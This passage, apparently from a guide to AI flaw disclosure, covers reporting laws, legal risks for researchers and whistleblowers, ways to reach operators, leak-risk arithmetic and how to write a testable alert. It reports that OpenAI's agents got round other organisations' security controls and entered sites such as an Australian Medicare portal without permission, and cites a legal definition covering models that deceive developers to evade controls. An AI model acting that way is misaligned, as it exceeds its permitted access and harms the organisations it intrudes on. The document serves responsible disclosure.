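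Article 14(8) also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, and to describe any measures they can take themselves. If it fails to do so in good time, the national response team may inform them instead. This is the closest current law comes to requiring that operators be alerted, and it could change the outcome of a case like Ray. Anyscale called the missing login a design decision, but that argument would be harder to make under the Act once attacks begin, because the Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. It is less certain that the Act would cover Ray at all, because it treats open-source software differently depending on how a company supplies it.

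The duty does not cover errors that occur without an attacker, such as the scribes' wrong drug names, because they are not exploited vulnerabilities. It may also exclude flaws in a model that customers use only as an online service, because the Act counts remote processing as part of a product only when the product needs it to perform one of its functions.

Reporting to the authorities creates its own risk. Manufacturers often have to report a flaw before a patch exists, so the central platform collects a list of serious unpatched weaknesses, which cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls "an extraordinary target". The delegated act lets authorities hold back disclosure of a reported vulnerability. This is sensible while attackers could use the details, but it means that a report to one authority does not guarantee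 that anyone else will be warned.

### American and Australian rules

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services.

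The definition of a critical safety incident excludes most flaws. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The last category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents each year, but this will be too late and too general to help a clinic with a particular product.

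New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Illinois has its own frontier-AI measure, SB 315. California and New York already differ on when to report and to whom, so a developer or employee in Illinois should check the text of SB 315.

Australia does not yet require AI companies to notify anyone of a breach by their agents. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October 2026 that such notification was at their own discretion, and that they would welcome a law. The government had ordered a review after an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare statistics portal. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the review's recommendations and promised mandatory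 reporting. The recommendation seems weaker than his promise. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, says the review asked the government to consider mandatory reporting.

The Australian plan has two features that the American laws lack. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that companies would have to inform affected parties within a set period, and that companies that report in time could get some protection from penalties. This protection might make a developer less afraid to act on an alert. But "affected parties" probably means those the incident has already affected, so other operators with the same latent flaw might still not be told.

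### Reports go up, and seldom across

These rules can fairly be criticised because most require information to be sent to an authority, and few require it to be sent to other operators of the same system. Of the eight duties in the table, excluding Australia's plan, only Article 20 and the Cyber Resilience Act's notice to users require a warning to the organisations that run the system, and only the notice to users is in force. Both can reach only the operators that the vendor can identify. No rule in the table requires one operator to warn another.

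Authorities can pass warnings on because, under Article 78(4) of the AI Act, their duty to protect trade secrets does not affect their rights and obligations on "the dissemination of warnings". An authority that receives reports from several hospitals can also see a pattern that no single hospital could. There is a reasonable case for sending reports to authorities first, particularly where wide circulation would help attackers, but the operators' protection then depends on an official deciding to warn them. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) predicts that reporting to regulators under the Cyber Resilience Act will put companies under more pressure to tell customers as well. This is plausible, but it is a law firm's forecast made before the reporting duty began.

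For now, a sender who wants other operators to know about a flaw should contact them directly or ask the vendor to confirm in writing that it has told them. Reporting the flaw to an authority is also worthwhile. In the EU, Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act complain to the market surveillance authority.

### Legal risks for an outside finder

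An outside researcher usually finds an AI flaw by using the product in ways its owner did not intend. Many terms of service forbid attempts to get round safeguards. A researcher who breaks these terms risks a claim for breach of contract, though losing the account is more likely. Without the account, the researcher cannot show the recipient the flaw again or check the repair.

Computer-misuse law carries heavier penalties. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes unauthorised access to a computer. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the Act, holding that someone allowed to access part of a computer does not violate it merely by doing so for an improper purpose. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Neither step settles how the law applies to testing AI systems. The department's policy does not stop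 a company from suing, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes testing an AI medical scribe for invented diagnoses. A researcher who types prompts into their own account is much safer legally than one who uses a flaw to open other customers' records, even if only to prove that it can be done.

Trade-secret law is less of a problem for outsiders. American law does not treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, and a model's answers to an ordinary user are hard to call secret. The law is less clear on hidden instructions that a researcher has extracted from a product, so the researcher should leave them out of any message that does not need them.

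*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two promises to remove these risks. A legal safe harbour would commit them not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, with independent bodies helping to decide who qualifies. Companies can object that malicious users would also call themselves researchers. The legal promise largely avoids this problem because it depends on how the person behaved. The technical promise is harder to run because the company has to decide whom to trust before seeing how they behave.

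A developer's promise binds only the developer. A researcher who probes a hospital's chatbot may need permission from the hospital, the product maker and the model's developer. A promise that covers private reports to the developer may not cover an alert to its customers. A sender who plans to warn operators should first check whether the developer's policy covers such alerts and, if the policy doesn't address them, ask the developer.

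### Protection for employees, and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can see logs, weights and test results that outsiders cannot, so they may find flaws that nobody else would. But they also owe their employer confidentiality, and whistleblower laws lift that duty only for certain information sent to certain recipients.

In the EU, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive protects employees, former employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through their work, provided they report it internally or to a competent authority. It also protects public disclosure, but under narrower conditions, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or the public faces imminent danger. Reports of a latent flaw may fall outside this protection, because the flaw may not breach any law that applies yet.

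SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither law lists an outside safety organisation or a company that uses the model as a permitted recipient.

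That omission matters because of a dispute at OpenAI. On 1 October 2026 the company told AFP that it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The Wall Street Journal named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI accused them of passing material to an unnamed outside AI-safety organisation.

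The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In a published letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

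OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions had anything to do with raising safety concerns, in a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI did not specify the further breach, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

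Whoever is right about the facts, the case is still a warning to employees. Korbak had an approved working relationship with an outside evaluator and still ended up in a dispute over what he could tell it. The researchers fear that the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety, and employees elsewhere could become reluctant too. A company that wants its staff to help outside evaluators could make them less afraid to speak by putting in writing what they may share and who can approve the rest.

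An employee who finds a flaw in a system that other organisations run should take legal advice before contacting them. The safer first step is usually a written internal report asking the employer to warn its customers. If the employer refuses and the flaw may break the law, the employee is better protected when reporting it to a regulator than to an operator or an evaluator, even though the operator could act sooner.

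## Finding the recipient, whether one operator or thousands

An alert can't protect anyone until it reaches someone who can change how the system runs. A sender who knows of one operator, such as a hospital, may be able to find that person with a few phone calls. When thousands of organisations run the same model, the sender probably can't name most of them, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

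### One known operator

The operator's security team is usually the best first contact for a flaw that outsiders can exploit. Its staff expect reports from strangers, know how to keep details private and can find out who runs a given system. But a team that mostly deals with intruders may not see it as its job to handle other errors, such as an AI medical scribe recording the wrong drug name.

Many organisations publish the team's address in a file called security.txt at a standard location on their website. The Internet Engineering Task Force published the format in 2022 as a technical specification, RFC 9116. The file must give a contact and an expiry date, and it can also link to an encryption key and a disclosure policy. A sender can read it without alerting anyone. However, an intruder who controls the website can change the file, and an out-of-date one may direct reports to a mailbox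 that nobody reads.

A named executive may have authority that the security team lacks. A hospital's chief medical officer, for example, can tell doctors to check their AI-written notes today, which the security team probably can't. Executives also forward messages to colleagues, so a detailed alert sent to one may spread quickly inside the organisation. In the EU, many organisations must appoint a data protection officer and publish that person's contact details. The officer is a useful contact if the flaw exposes personal data.

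The customer's account manager at the vendor often knows who runs the product, and an outsider may have no other way to find out. But account managers have a commercial reason to soften bad news, so the sender should ask for an introduction and deliver the alert directly.

A national response team, the body that handles computer-security incidents for a country, can pass on a warning when the operator doesn't answer or would distrust a stranger. Cimpanu (2024), in *CISA sent 2,100+ pre-ransomware alerts this year*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, used tips from private companies to send 2,131 notices in 2024 to American organisations where it saw early signs of a ransomware attack. Those tips concerned criminals, and a response team may take less interest in a model that makes mistakes without an attacker. For a medical product, a health authority may be a better choice.

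A small clinic may have no security team, no security.txt file and no executive other than the doctor who owns it, so the sender should phone and ask for the practice manager.

### Checking a contact without revealing the flaw

In the first message, the sender only needs to find the right person. They can give their name and employer, say that they have found a flaw in an AI system the organisation uses and want no payment, and ask who should receive the details and how to send them. They should leave out the product's name and the input that triggers the flaw.

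When someone replies, the sender should confirm that person's identity through a second source. The sender can take a phone number from the organisation's main website or a public register, not from the reply, and ask the switchboard whether the person works there and in what role. If the two plan to encrypt the alert, they can read the key's fingerprint, a short code that identifies it, to each other over the phone. The sender should name the product only after these checks, and should then ask whether the organisation still uses it, because a former customer doesn't need the details.

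A message kept vague out of caution looks like fraud when it comes from a stranger, so the recipient needs a way to check the sender too. PRODAFT, a security company that notifies victims of attacks, publishes an email address and an encryption key for anyone who wants to verify its notices. Even so, only 32% of the companies it notifies respond. An academic can offer a university phone number and the name of a colleague who will vouch for them. If harm may already be happening and nobody has replied within a day or two, the sender should try another contact instead of resending the same vague message.

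### The twelve reporting forms

Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, even though developers are supposed to be easier to find than operators because many invite reports. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Developers often have two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report. Some researchers asked Longpre's team where to report flaws that affected several developers, and the team often pointed them to several forms, each with different questions.

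The table below gives their comparison of twelve reporting systems. "Coordinates" means the organisation has a process for sharing reports with others, such as affected vendors or governments.

| System | Accepts reports about | Anonymous reports | Coordinates | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (through HackerOne) | Its own systems | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google AI bug form | Its own systems | No | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
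| OpenAI content form | Its own systems | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |
| OpenAI (through Bugcrowd) | Its own systems | No | Yes | 4 | 7 |
| CERT/CC | Any system | Yes | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any system | No | Yes | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | No | Yes | 15 | 53 |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any system | No | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Any system | No | Yes | 9 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | Yes | No | 7 | 19 |
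| AIAAIC Repository | Any system | No | No | 9 | 10 |
| OECD framework | Any system | No | Yes | 7 | 29 |

Only three of the twelve accept anonymous reports, which matters to an employee who fears dismissal. Eight coordinate with other organisations. CERT/CC is the only one that accepts reports about any system, allows anonymity and coordinates, so it is a sensible default for a security flaw that affects several developers. The OECD entry is a framework that some governments use internally, and the public can't submit a report through it yet.

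The number of fields ranges from 7 to 53, which reflects a disagreement between recipients, who want detail so they can sort reports faster, and finders, who give up on long forms. Even the longer forms can leave out what recipients need most, which is whether a flaw is already public or soon will be. Coordinators and other recipients told the researchers that they need this information to decide what to handle first, but only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about it.

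Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, six for incident databases, five for AI safety organisations, four for coordination bodies and three for bug-bounty platforms, which pay people for finding flaws. The other eight came from bodies such as the OECD and RAND. The list has no category for operators such as hospitals or banks, and most of the organisations were North American or European. The survey therefore provides good evidence about reporting to developers and coordinators, but little about how an operator would want to receive an alert.

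### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues used the results to build FLARE-AI, a free, open-source form that produces one report for many recipients. At the start, the finder states whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the normal process stops, because even holding such evidence may be a crime, and the form directs the finder to the proper authorities. Answers about harm and bad intent sort each report and determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a finder with more to say can fill in up to 30.

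FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read. If the finder has named a model, the form adds the model's developer and the relevant coordinators and databases to a list of suggested recipients. The finder can choose from dozens of organisations, and the form sends the report to each one selected, by email or directly into its reporting system. It can also convert the report into the format that CERT/CC uses. A finder who would rather contact recipients personally can download the file without sending it through the form. By default the service keeps no copy, which makes it a less attractive target for anyone looking for unfixed flaws.

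This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, and several recipients have committed to taking part. But nobody has measured whether the form speeds up repairs. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to changes such as an "unknown" option. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work whether the form changes how many people report, how quickly recipients sort the reports and how well they coordinate.

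The form also does little for operators, because it lists only developers, agencies, databases and coordinators. The team also defers work on flaws that pass from a model into the products built on it. A finder could use FLARE-AI to tell a model's developer about the scribes' drug-name errors but would still need another way to reach the clinics.

### Four routes to many operators

A sender who wants to warn hundreds or thousands of operators needs either an organisation that already knows who they are or a way to find their machines. Both are hard to get, even in ordinary security work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Improving Private Sector Cyber Victim Notification and Support* (2025) calls timely notice to victims of cyberattacks a challenge and discusses using proxies and representative organisations.

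| Route | Whom it can reach | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's customer notice | Direct customers, often through an account administrator | Operators of downloaded copies or of products built on the model |
| Coordinator | Affected developers, and operators through its contacts | Operators that neither it nor its contacts can identify |
| Industry sharing body | Its members | Everyone else |
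| Scan for exposed servers | Organisations whose servers answer from the internet | Operators of hosted models and systems behind a firewall |

#### Customer notices

The developer of a hosted model has the best list of operators, because it knows which accounts send requests and has an email address for each. It can also check its logs for the customers who used the affected feature. However, the sender has to convince the developer that the flaw exists and let it choose the wording of the warning.

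After a breach at Mixpanel, its web analytics supplier, OpenAI told business customers that it would email affected users directly or contact their organisation's administrator. A notice about a flaw in a model would probably reach customers the same way, though this breach did not involve one. The administrator may be someone in IT who set up the account two years ago and doesn't know which doctors depend on it. The notice should ask the administrator to forward it to whoever is responsible for the work the system does.

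OpenAI has also had to notify organisations that were not necessarily its customers. During training and testing, its AI agents had got into or interfered with other organisations' websites, and by 26 September 2026 it had notified more than 100 of them. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company sends a notice if a model got round an organisation's security controls without permission or made its services less available. If it can't tell whether the data was meant to be public, it tends to notify the organisation. OpenAI stresses that a notice does not prove that its agents saw private information.

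Most of the work is finding out whom to tell. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, month by month, on roughly 7,000 specialised processors, which costs more than half a million dollars a day. After a broad search, AI systems narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators then examine each case. According to CNA, OpenAI has said the review will take months. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) adds that the company expects to send more notices.

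Finding and notifying affected organisations can take months. In June, OpenAI's agents accessed four Australian government bodies' websites, including the Medicare statistics portal. The company discovered this in mid-August and told the agencies between 10 and 24 September. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew what had happened, but it then took another three and a half to six weeks to notify the agencies. A developer that has already identified an affected organisation could send a short first notice within days and follow it with the full findings.

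These were notices about incidents, so the logs showed which organisations to contact. A latent flaw may leave no such record. The developer can list the customers who use the affected model, but it may be unable to tell which of them the flaw will harm, and would then have to warn them all.

#### Coordinators

A coordinator can find contacts that an individual can't, and a developer may take its message more seriously. It can also keep a finder's name private and arrange a common date for several developers. Google Cloud's *Mandiant Victim Notification Program* describes a similar arrangement for victims of cyberattacks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, works with US agencies and regional response teams abroad so that its notices reach victims through the most direct local channel.

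CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE have begun to handle AI flaws, but their procedures and contacts come from software security. The vendor is normally the main recipient. A sender who wants operators warned before a fix exists should ask for this and suggest which national teams or professional bodies could pass the warning on. For the Ontario scribes, OntarioMD is the obvious choice because it already sends guidance to the doctors.

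#### Industry sharing bodies and the Frontier Model Forum

An industry body can circulate a warning among organisations that have already agreed on rules for keeping it private. How useful this is depends on who the body's members are. Health-ISAC shares security information among hospitals and other health organisations, so its members are operators. The Frontier Model Forum's six members are large AI developers, including Microsoft and OpenAI.

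The six signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that it covers:

- vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data
- threats, such as details of people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons

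The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses: threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, internal safety guidance, monitoring, and finding weaknesses in a member's own systems. None of these clearly covers warning customers. A member that learns about a jailbreak from a competitor can test its own model and strengthen its safeguards, but it is unclear from the published summary whether the member may tell a customer, such as a bank, to watch for the same attack.

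A good argument for keeping the agreement narrow is that companies share more candidly if they know a competitor can't use the information to improve its products. The Forum also had to set up legal protections for intellectual property and make sure the sharing did not breach competition law.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. By May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". The results are hard to judge because the Forum has not said how many flaws members shared, how many they repaired or how long this took. I expect competitors found the shared jailbreaks useful, but the Forum's word is the only evidence that they did.

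The agreement leaves out operators, outside researchers and every other developer. The Forum intends to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, and is exploring how to share with governments. For now, an outside finder can only report a flaw to a member and ask it to pass the report on to the other five.

#### Scans for exposed servers

A scan identifies machines rather than the organisations that run them. Software contacts large numbers of internet addresses and records which ones answer in a way that suggests a vulnerable program. Shadowserver, a nonprofit, sends free daily reports of such machines to organisations and national response teams. Its *Collaborative response to emerging critical RCE vulnerabilities in exposed edge devices* describes the nonprofit's partners as network owners of all types and sizes, law enforcement and security researchers.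 DIVD, a Dutch volunteer group, also does this work at scale. Its *Over 1 Million Notifications* counts 1,295,494 internet addresses across 143 cases, or about 9,000 per case.

A machine's address doesn't always show whom to warn, because it may belong to a cloud company that rents the machine to someone else. The scanner then needs the cloud company or a national team to forward the warning.

Scans would have suited the Ray flaw, because the exposed interface responded to anyone who connected to it. They can't find operators affected by a flaw in a hosted model, because those operators don't run the model on a server of their own. Scans also work poorly when a server doesn't reveal which model it runs. Sending it a harmful prompt to find out could count as unauthorised access, so a sender should leave scanning to groups with experience and legal advice.

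### How the risk of a leak grows

Anyone told about a flaw may forward the details carelessly, lose them to an intruder or give them to a journalist. Suppose each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n recipients keep the secret is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten recipients, passes 50% at 69 and reaches about 63% with a hundred.

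| Chance that each recipient leaks | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The 1% is only an illustration. It is also doubtful that recipients leak independently, because one event, such as a journalist phoning every hospital on a list, can lead several of them to talk. If recipients tend to leak together, the chance of at least one leak is lower than the table shows. On the other hand, an alert to one hospital may have twenty readers, and the sender should count all of them. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking, a finder who used FLARE-AI to send full details to 30 organisations would face a 26% chance of at least one leak.

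The number of recipients affects the risk from leaks most when they all hold the same exploitable details. A leak matters little for a flaw such as the scribes' drug-name errors, which gives attackers nothing to exploit. OpenAI's hundred notices presumably described different events on different websites, so a leak from one recipient would expose only that organisation.

### Staged notification

The sender can reduce the risk by telling a few organisations first and the rest later. Suppose the 1% applies to a recipient who holds the details for 30 days, and that the risk builds up evenly over time. If the sender tells 100 organisations on the first day, the chance of a leak before publication on day 30 is 63%. If the sender tells five on the first day and the other 95 only three days before publication, the chance falls to about 14%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because people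 are most likely to talk about a warning just after it arrives.

This approach leaves 95 operators running the flawed system for 27 days without knowing about the flaw. That is acceptable only if they could have done nothing useful in that time. If they could have switched off a feature, the sender should send every operator a short warning on the first day and give the steps that reproduce the flaw only to the developer and perhaps a coordinator. If each of those two recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the steps, the total risk is about 2%. The short warning may still leak and show attackers roughly where to look, but by then the operators who acted on it will have protected themselves.

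When the sender has to warn some operators before others, those whose users face the worst harm should come first, provided they can act on the warning. A hospital that uses a model to rank emergency patients should hear before a shop that uses it to write product descriptions. Small clinics may have the fewest other safeguards, but they will hear last if the sender starts with the largest companies because those have security teams and the sender knows whom to call. A professional body that can reach all the clinics on the same day partly solves this.

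The sender should agree on the dates of each stage in advance and have the later messages ready. If the details leak during the first stage, the sender should tell the remaining operators the same day, since there is no longer any reason to keep them waiting.

### Models that anyone can download

Staging relies on the sender eventually being able to reach everyone, which is rarely possible with downloadable weights. The people who run a website that distributes a model may know how many times it has been downloaded but not which organisations use it. Hugging Face lets a model's author require people to share their username and email address before downloading, but the resulting list leaves out anyone who gets the model from a colleague or downloads a version someone else has adapted.

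Even a complete list of operators would not keep the flaw secret for long. If each of 1,000 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking it, a leak is almost certain. Telling them all privately is therefore much like publishing the flaw, except that some operators won't hear about it. The private stage should include only recipients who can protect many others, starting with the developer. Companies that host the model come next, because a host that adds one filter protects every customer it serves. The sender might also include a few operators whose failure would endanger lives.

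Everyone else has to learn from a public notice. Once it is out, a scan can help find some of the exposed servers, and national teams can forward the notice to their contacts. The developer should also put the warning at the top of the model's download page and in the notes for the next release, where operators who are on nobody's contact list are most likely to see it.

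## Writing an alert that the recipient can test and act on

The person who opens an alert has to decide whether the flaw is real and what to do until it is repaired. They may not know the sender and may know little about how the AI system works. A good alert lets them check the claim on their own system and protect people the same day.

American makers of medicines and medical devices send recall letters, and European device makers send field safety notices, which tell users how to reduce a risk of death or serious harm. Both are useful models for an alert about an AI system, although manufacturers write these letters and an outsider may have to write the alert.

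In this invented example, a hospital uses an AI assistant called Letterlight to summarise the letters it receives about patients. Ruth Calloway, a university lecturer, notices that the summary sometimes omits a drug allergy when the letter contains a table. She writes 200 letters about imaginary patients, each with an allergy and a table, and runs each one through Letterlight once. The allergy is missing from 14 summaries. She replaces the tables with ordinary sentences and runs the 200 letters again, and every summary includes the allergy.

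### The sender and the system

Calloway's alert should start with her name, her job and a way to verify both, such as the switchboard number on the university's website. She may have proved her identity to her first contact at the hospital, but that person will forward the alert to colleagues who have never heard of her and may take it for fraud or a sales pitch. She should also disclose any interest in the outcome, such as paid work for a competitor of Letterlight.

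The alert then has to identify the system precisely enough for the recipient to test the same one. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the access route and the location, since location can affect which laws apply. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Several developers also wanted an identifier for the session in which the flaw appeared, to help them find it in their logs.

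Calloway tested Letterlight 4.1 through its website with the default settings. The hospital may run the same version inside its patient-records software, with its own instructions. If her alert doesn't say how she accessed the model and which settings she used, the hospital could test a different configuration, see no omissions and conclude that she was wrong. She should also give the dates and times of her tests, because a developer can change a hosted model without changing its name.

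### What goes wrong, and how often

The description should include both what the system did and what it should have done. Academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted suggested asking reporters for both. A recipient who sees only a summary that omits an allergy might think the assistant was being concise. The omission is harder to dismiss if the alert also explains that a summary should list every drug allergy in the letter.

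Calloway doesn't need to explain the cause. She knows that tables make the difference, but not why. The British medical regulator, the MHRA, tells manufacturers not to delay a safety notice while they look for the cause, according to THIIS's *MHRA advise FSN*. An outsider has even less reason to wait, because the developer is better placed to find the cause.

The rate needs more care. Longpre and Appel recommend that a report about a model's outputs include figures on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. Calloway's figure is 14 out of 200, or 7%, but another 200 letters would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% interval shows how far off the figure could plausibly be. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

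(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.07), n is the number of trials (200) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 4.2% to 11.4%, or roughly 4% to 11%.

At this rate, if the hospital receives 300 letters a day that contain both a table and an allergy, it should expect about 21 omissions a day, with a range of 13 to 34. The range is for the long-run average, so a single day could fall outside it. The estimate assumes that Calloway's letters resemble real ones, which she can't confirm without seeing the hospital's post.

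The alert must also make clear which letters the rate applies to. If only a fifth of the hospital's letters have a table and an allergy, and the assistant handles the rest correctly, the rate across all letters is 1.4%. A hospital that tests a random batch of its letters would see a far lower failure rate than Calloway did, although the danger to patients whose letters have both is the same.

#### Why a quick check misleads

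A busy recipient might try ten letters with tables, find the allergy in every summary and close the case. But if the true failure rate is 7%, a check of ten letters would miss the flaw about 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰).

The hospital needs 42 letters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission, because 0.93ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is ln 0.05 / ln 0.93, or about 41.3. If the true omission rate is at the bottom of Calloway's interval, it needs 70.

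| Letters tested | Chance of no omission if the true rate is 4.2% | If it is 7% | If it is 11.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 48% | 30% |
| 20 | 42% | 23% | 9% |
| 42 | 16% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 70 | 5% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

Calloway must therefore state how many trials she ran, and she should ask the hospital to do the same when it replies. "We could not reproduce this" means little without the number of trials. If the flaw doesn't appear in ten trials, that rules out only rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence.

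She can also save the hospital most of this work. Suppose she reruns each of the 14 failing letters ten times, and one of them loses the allergy in eight runs. That letter will probably fail a little less often in later runs, because she picked the worst of 14. But even if it fails only half the time, the hospital has a 97% chance of seeing at least one omission in five runs (1 − 0.5⁵), which it could do in a few minutes.

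That letter can show the hospital that its own system has the flaw, but not how common the flaw is. Calloway should attach it as a demonstration and still give 7% as the failure rate. If she reported an 80% rate, the hospital would soon find a much lower one in its own tests, and its staff might stop believing the rest of the alert.

### Who could be hurt, and what to do today

An omission does not always injure someone, because a doctor may read the full letter or a pharmacist may catch the mistake. The form for European field safety notices has separate fields for the probability of the problem and the predicted risk to patients. According to a guide to the form, *Questions and Answers to fill in the Field Safety Notice (FSN)* (2018), manufacturers should also describe the greatest threat if users ignore the advice and any risk that remains if they follow it.

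In Calloway's case, the most serious risk is that a doctor relies on the summary and prescribes a drug that causes a severe allergic reaction. She has no data on how often that would happen, so she shouldn't write that 21 patients a day are in danger of dying. But if she leaves out the risk, the hospital's IT staff may file the alert as a formatting problem.

The instructions should list, in order, the steps the recipient can take now. The hospital can tell staff to read allergies in the original letter before prescribing anything. It may also be able to turn off summaries for letters with tables. Calloway doesn't know how the hospital works, so she should be cautious about asking it to switch off the whole assistant, because that could delay urgent letters.

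Patients whose letters the assistant has already summarised need attention too. The Global Harmonization Task Force's *Medical Devices Post Market Surveillance* (2006), non-binding guidance from a group of regulators and device makers, recommends including any action for people already treated with the affected device. If the hospital has run version 4.1 for 20 working days, it has summarised about 6,000 such letters. At 7%, about 420 of those summaries (range roughly 250 to 680) lack an allergy. An alert that covers only new letters would leave those summaries in the files.

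Each action also needs a deadline. Checking allergies can start today. Reviewing 6,000 letters will take longer, so the hospital should begin with patients about to receive a new prescription. THIIS reports that missing or badly explained instructions are among the common mistakes the MHRA finds in safety notices. A recipient who gets no clear instruction is likely to forward the warning to the vendor and wait.

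### What is unknown, who else knows and when the public will hear

Calloway should list the gaps in her evidence that could change what the hospital does. She doesn't know whether the hospital's settings make the omissions more or less common, or whether earlier versions have the same flaw. If she hides these gaps and the hospital discovers them, its staff may doubt even the parts she tested well. But listing every doubt would make the warning harder to find, so she can leave out gaps that make no difference to the hospital.

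When manufacturers don't yet know when a repair will be ready, the guide to the European form tells them to write "unknown at present" and provides a place to say whether they expect to send further advice. Calloway can do the same when only the vendor can set the repair date.

The hospital also needs to know whom else Calloway has told. Coordinators asked Longpre and colleagues for a field showing whether the reporter had already contacted other agencies or companies, and how. If she gives the vendor's case number, the hospital can ask about the same case and the vendor won't start a second investigation. If she mentions no one, the hospital may wrongly assume the vendor is already working on a repair. She should not name other hospitals, since that would reveal which ones have the flaw.

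She should then say what she will publish, when, and what could make her change the date. Without this, the hospital can't plan how to answer worried patients, and it may learn of the publication from a journalist. The wording should be plain enough that nobody reads the date as a threat. If she doesn't plan to publish, she should say so.

The last part is a named contact, with a direct number, the hours they are available and a deputy. A shared mailbox is a poor substitute when a doctor has a question about a patient. Calloway should also ask the hospital to reply with what it has done. According to an MHRA (2025) flyer, replies to safety notices are the evidence the manufacturer and regulator need to follow progress. A read receipt doesn't provide this evidence, as British guidance on *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*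 (2025) points out.

### The alert on one page

Calloway's alert could look like this. The title contains the most urgent instruction, in case the reader gets no further.

> **URGENT: check drug allergies in the original letter, not the AI summary**
>
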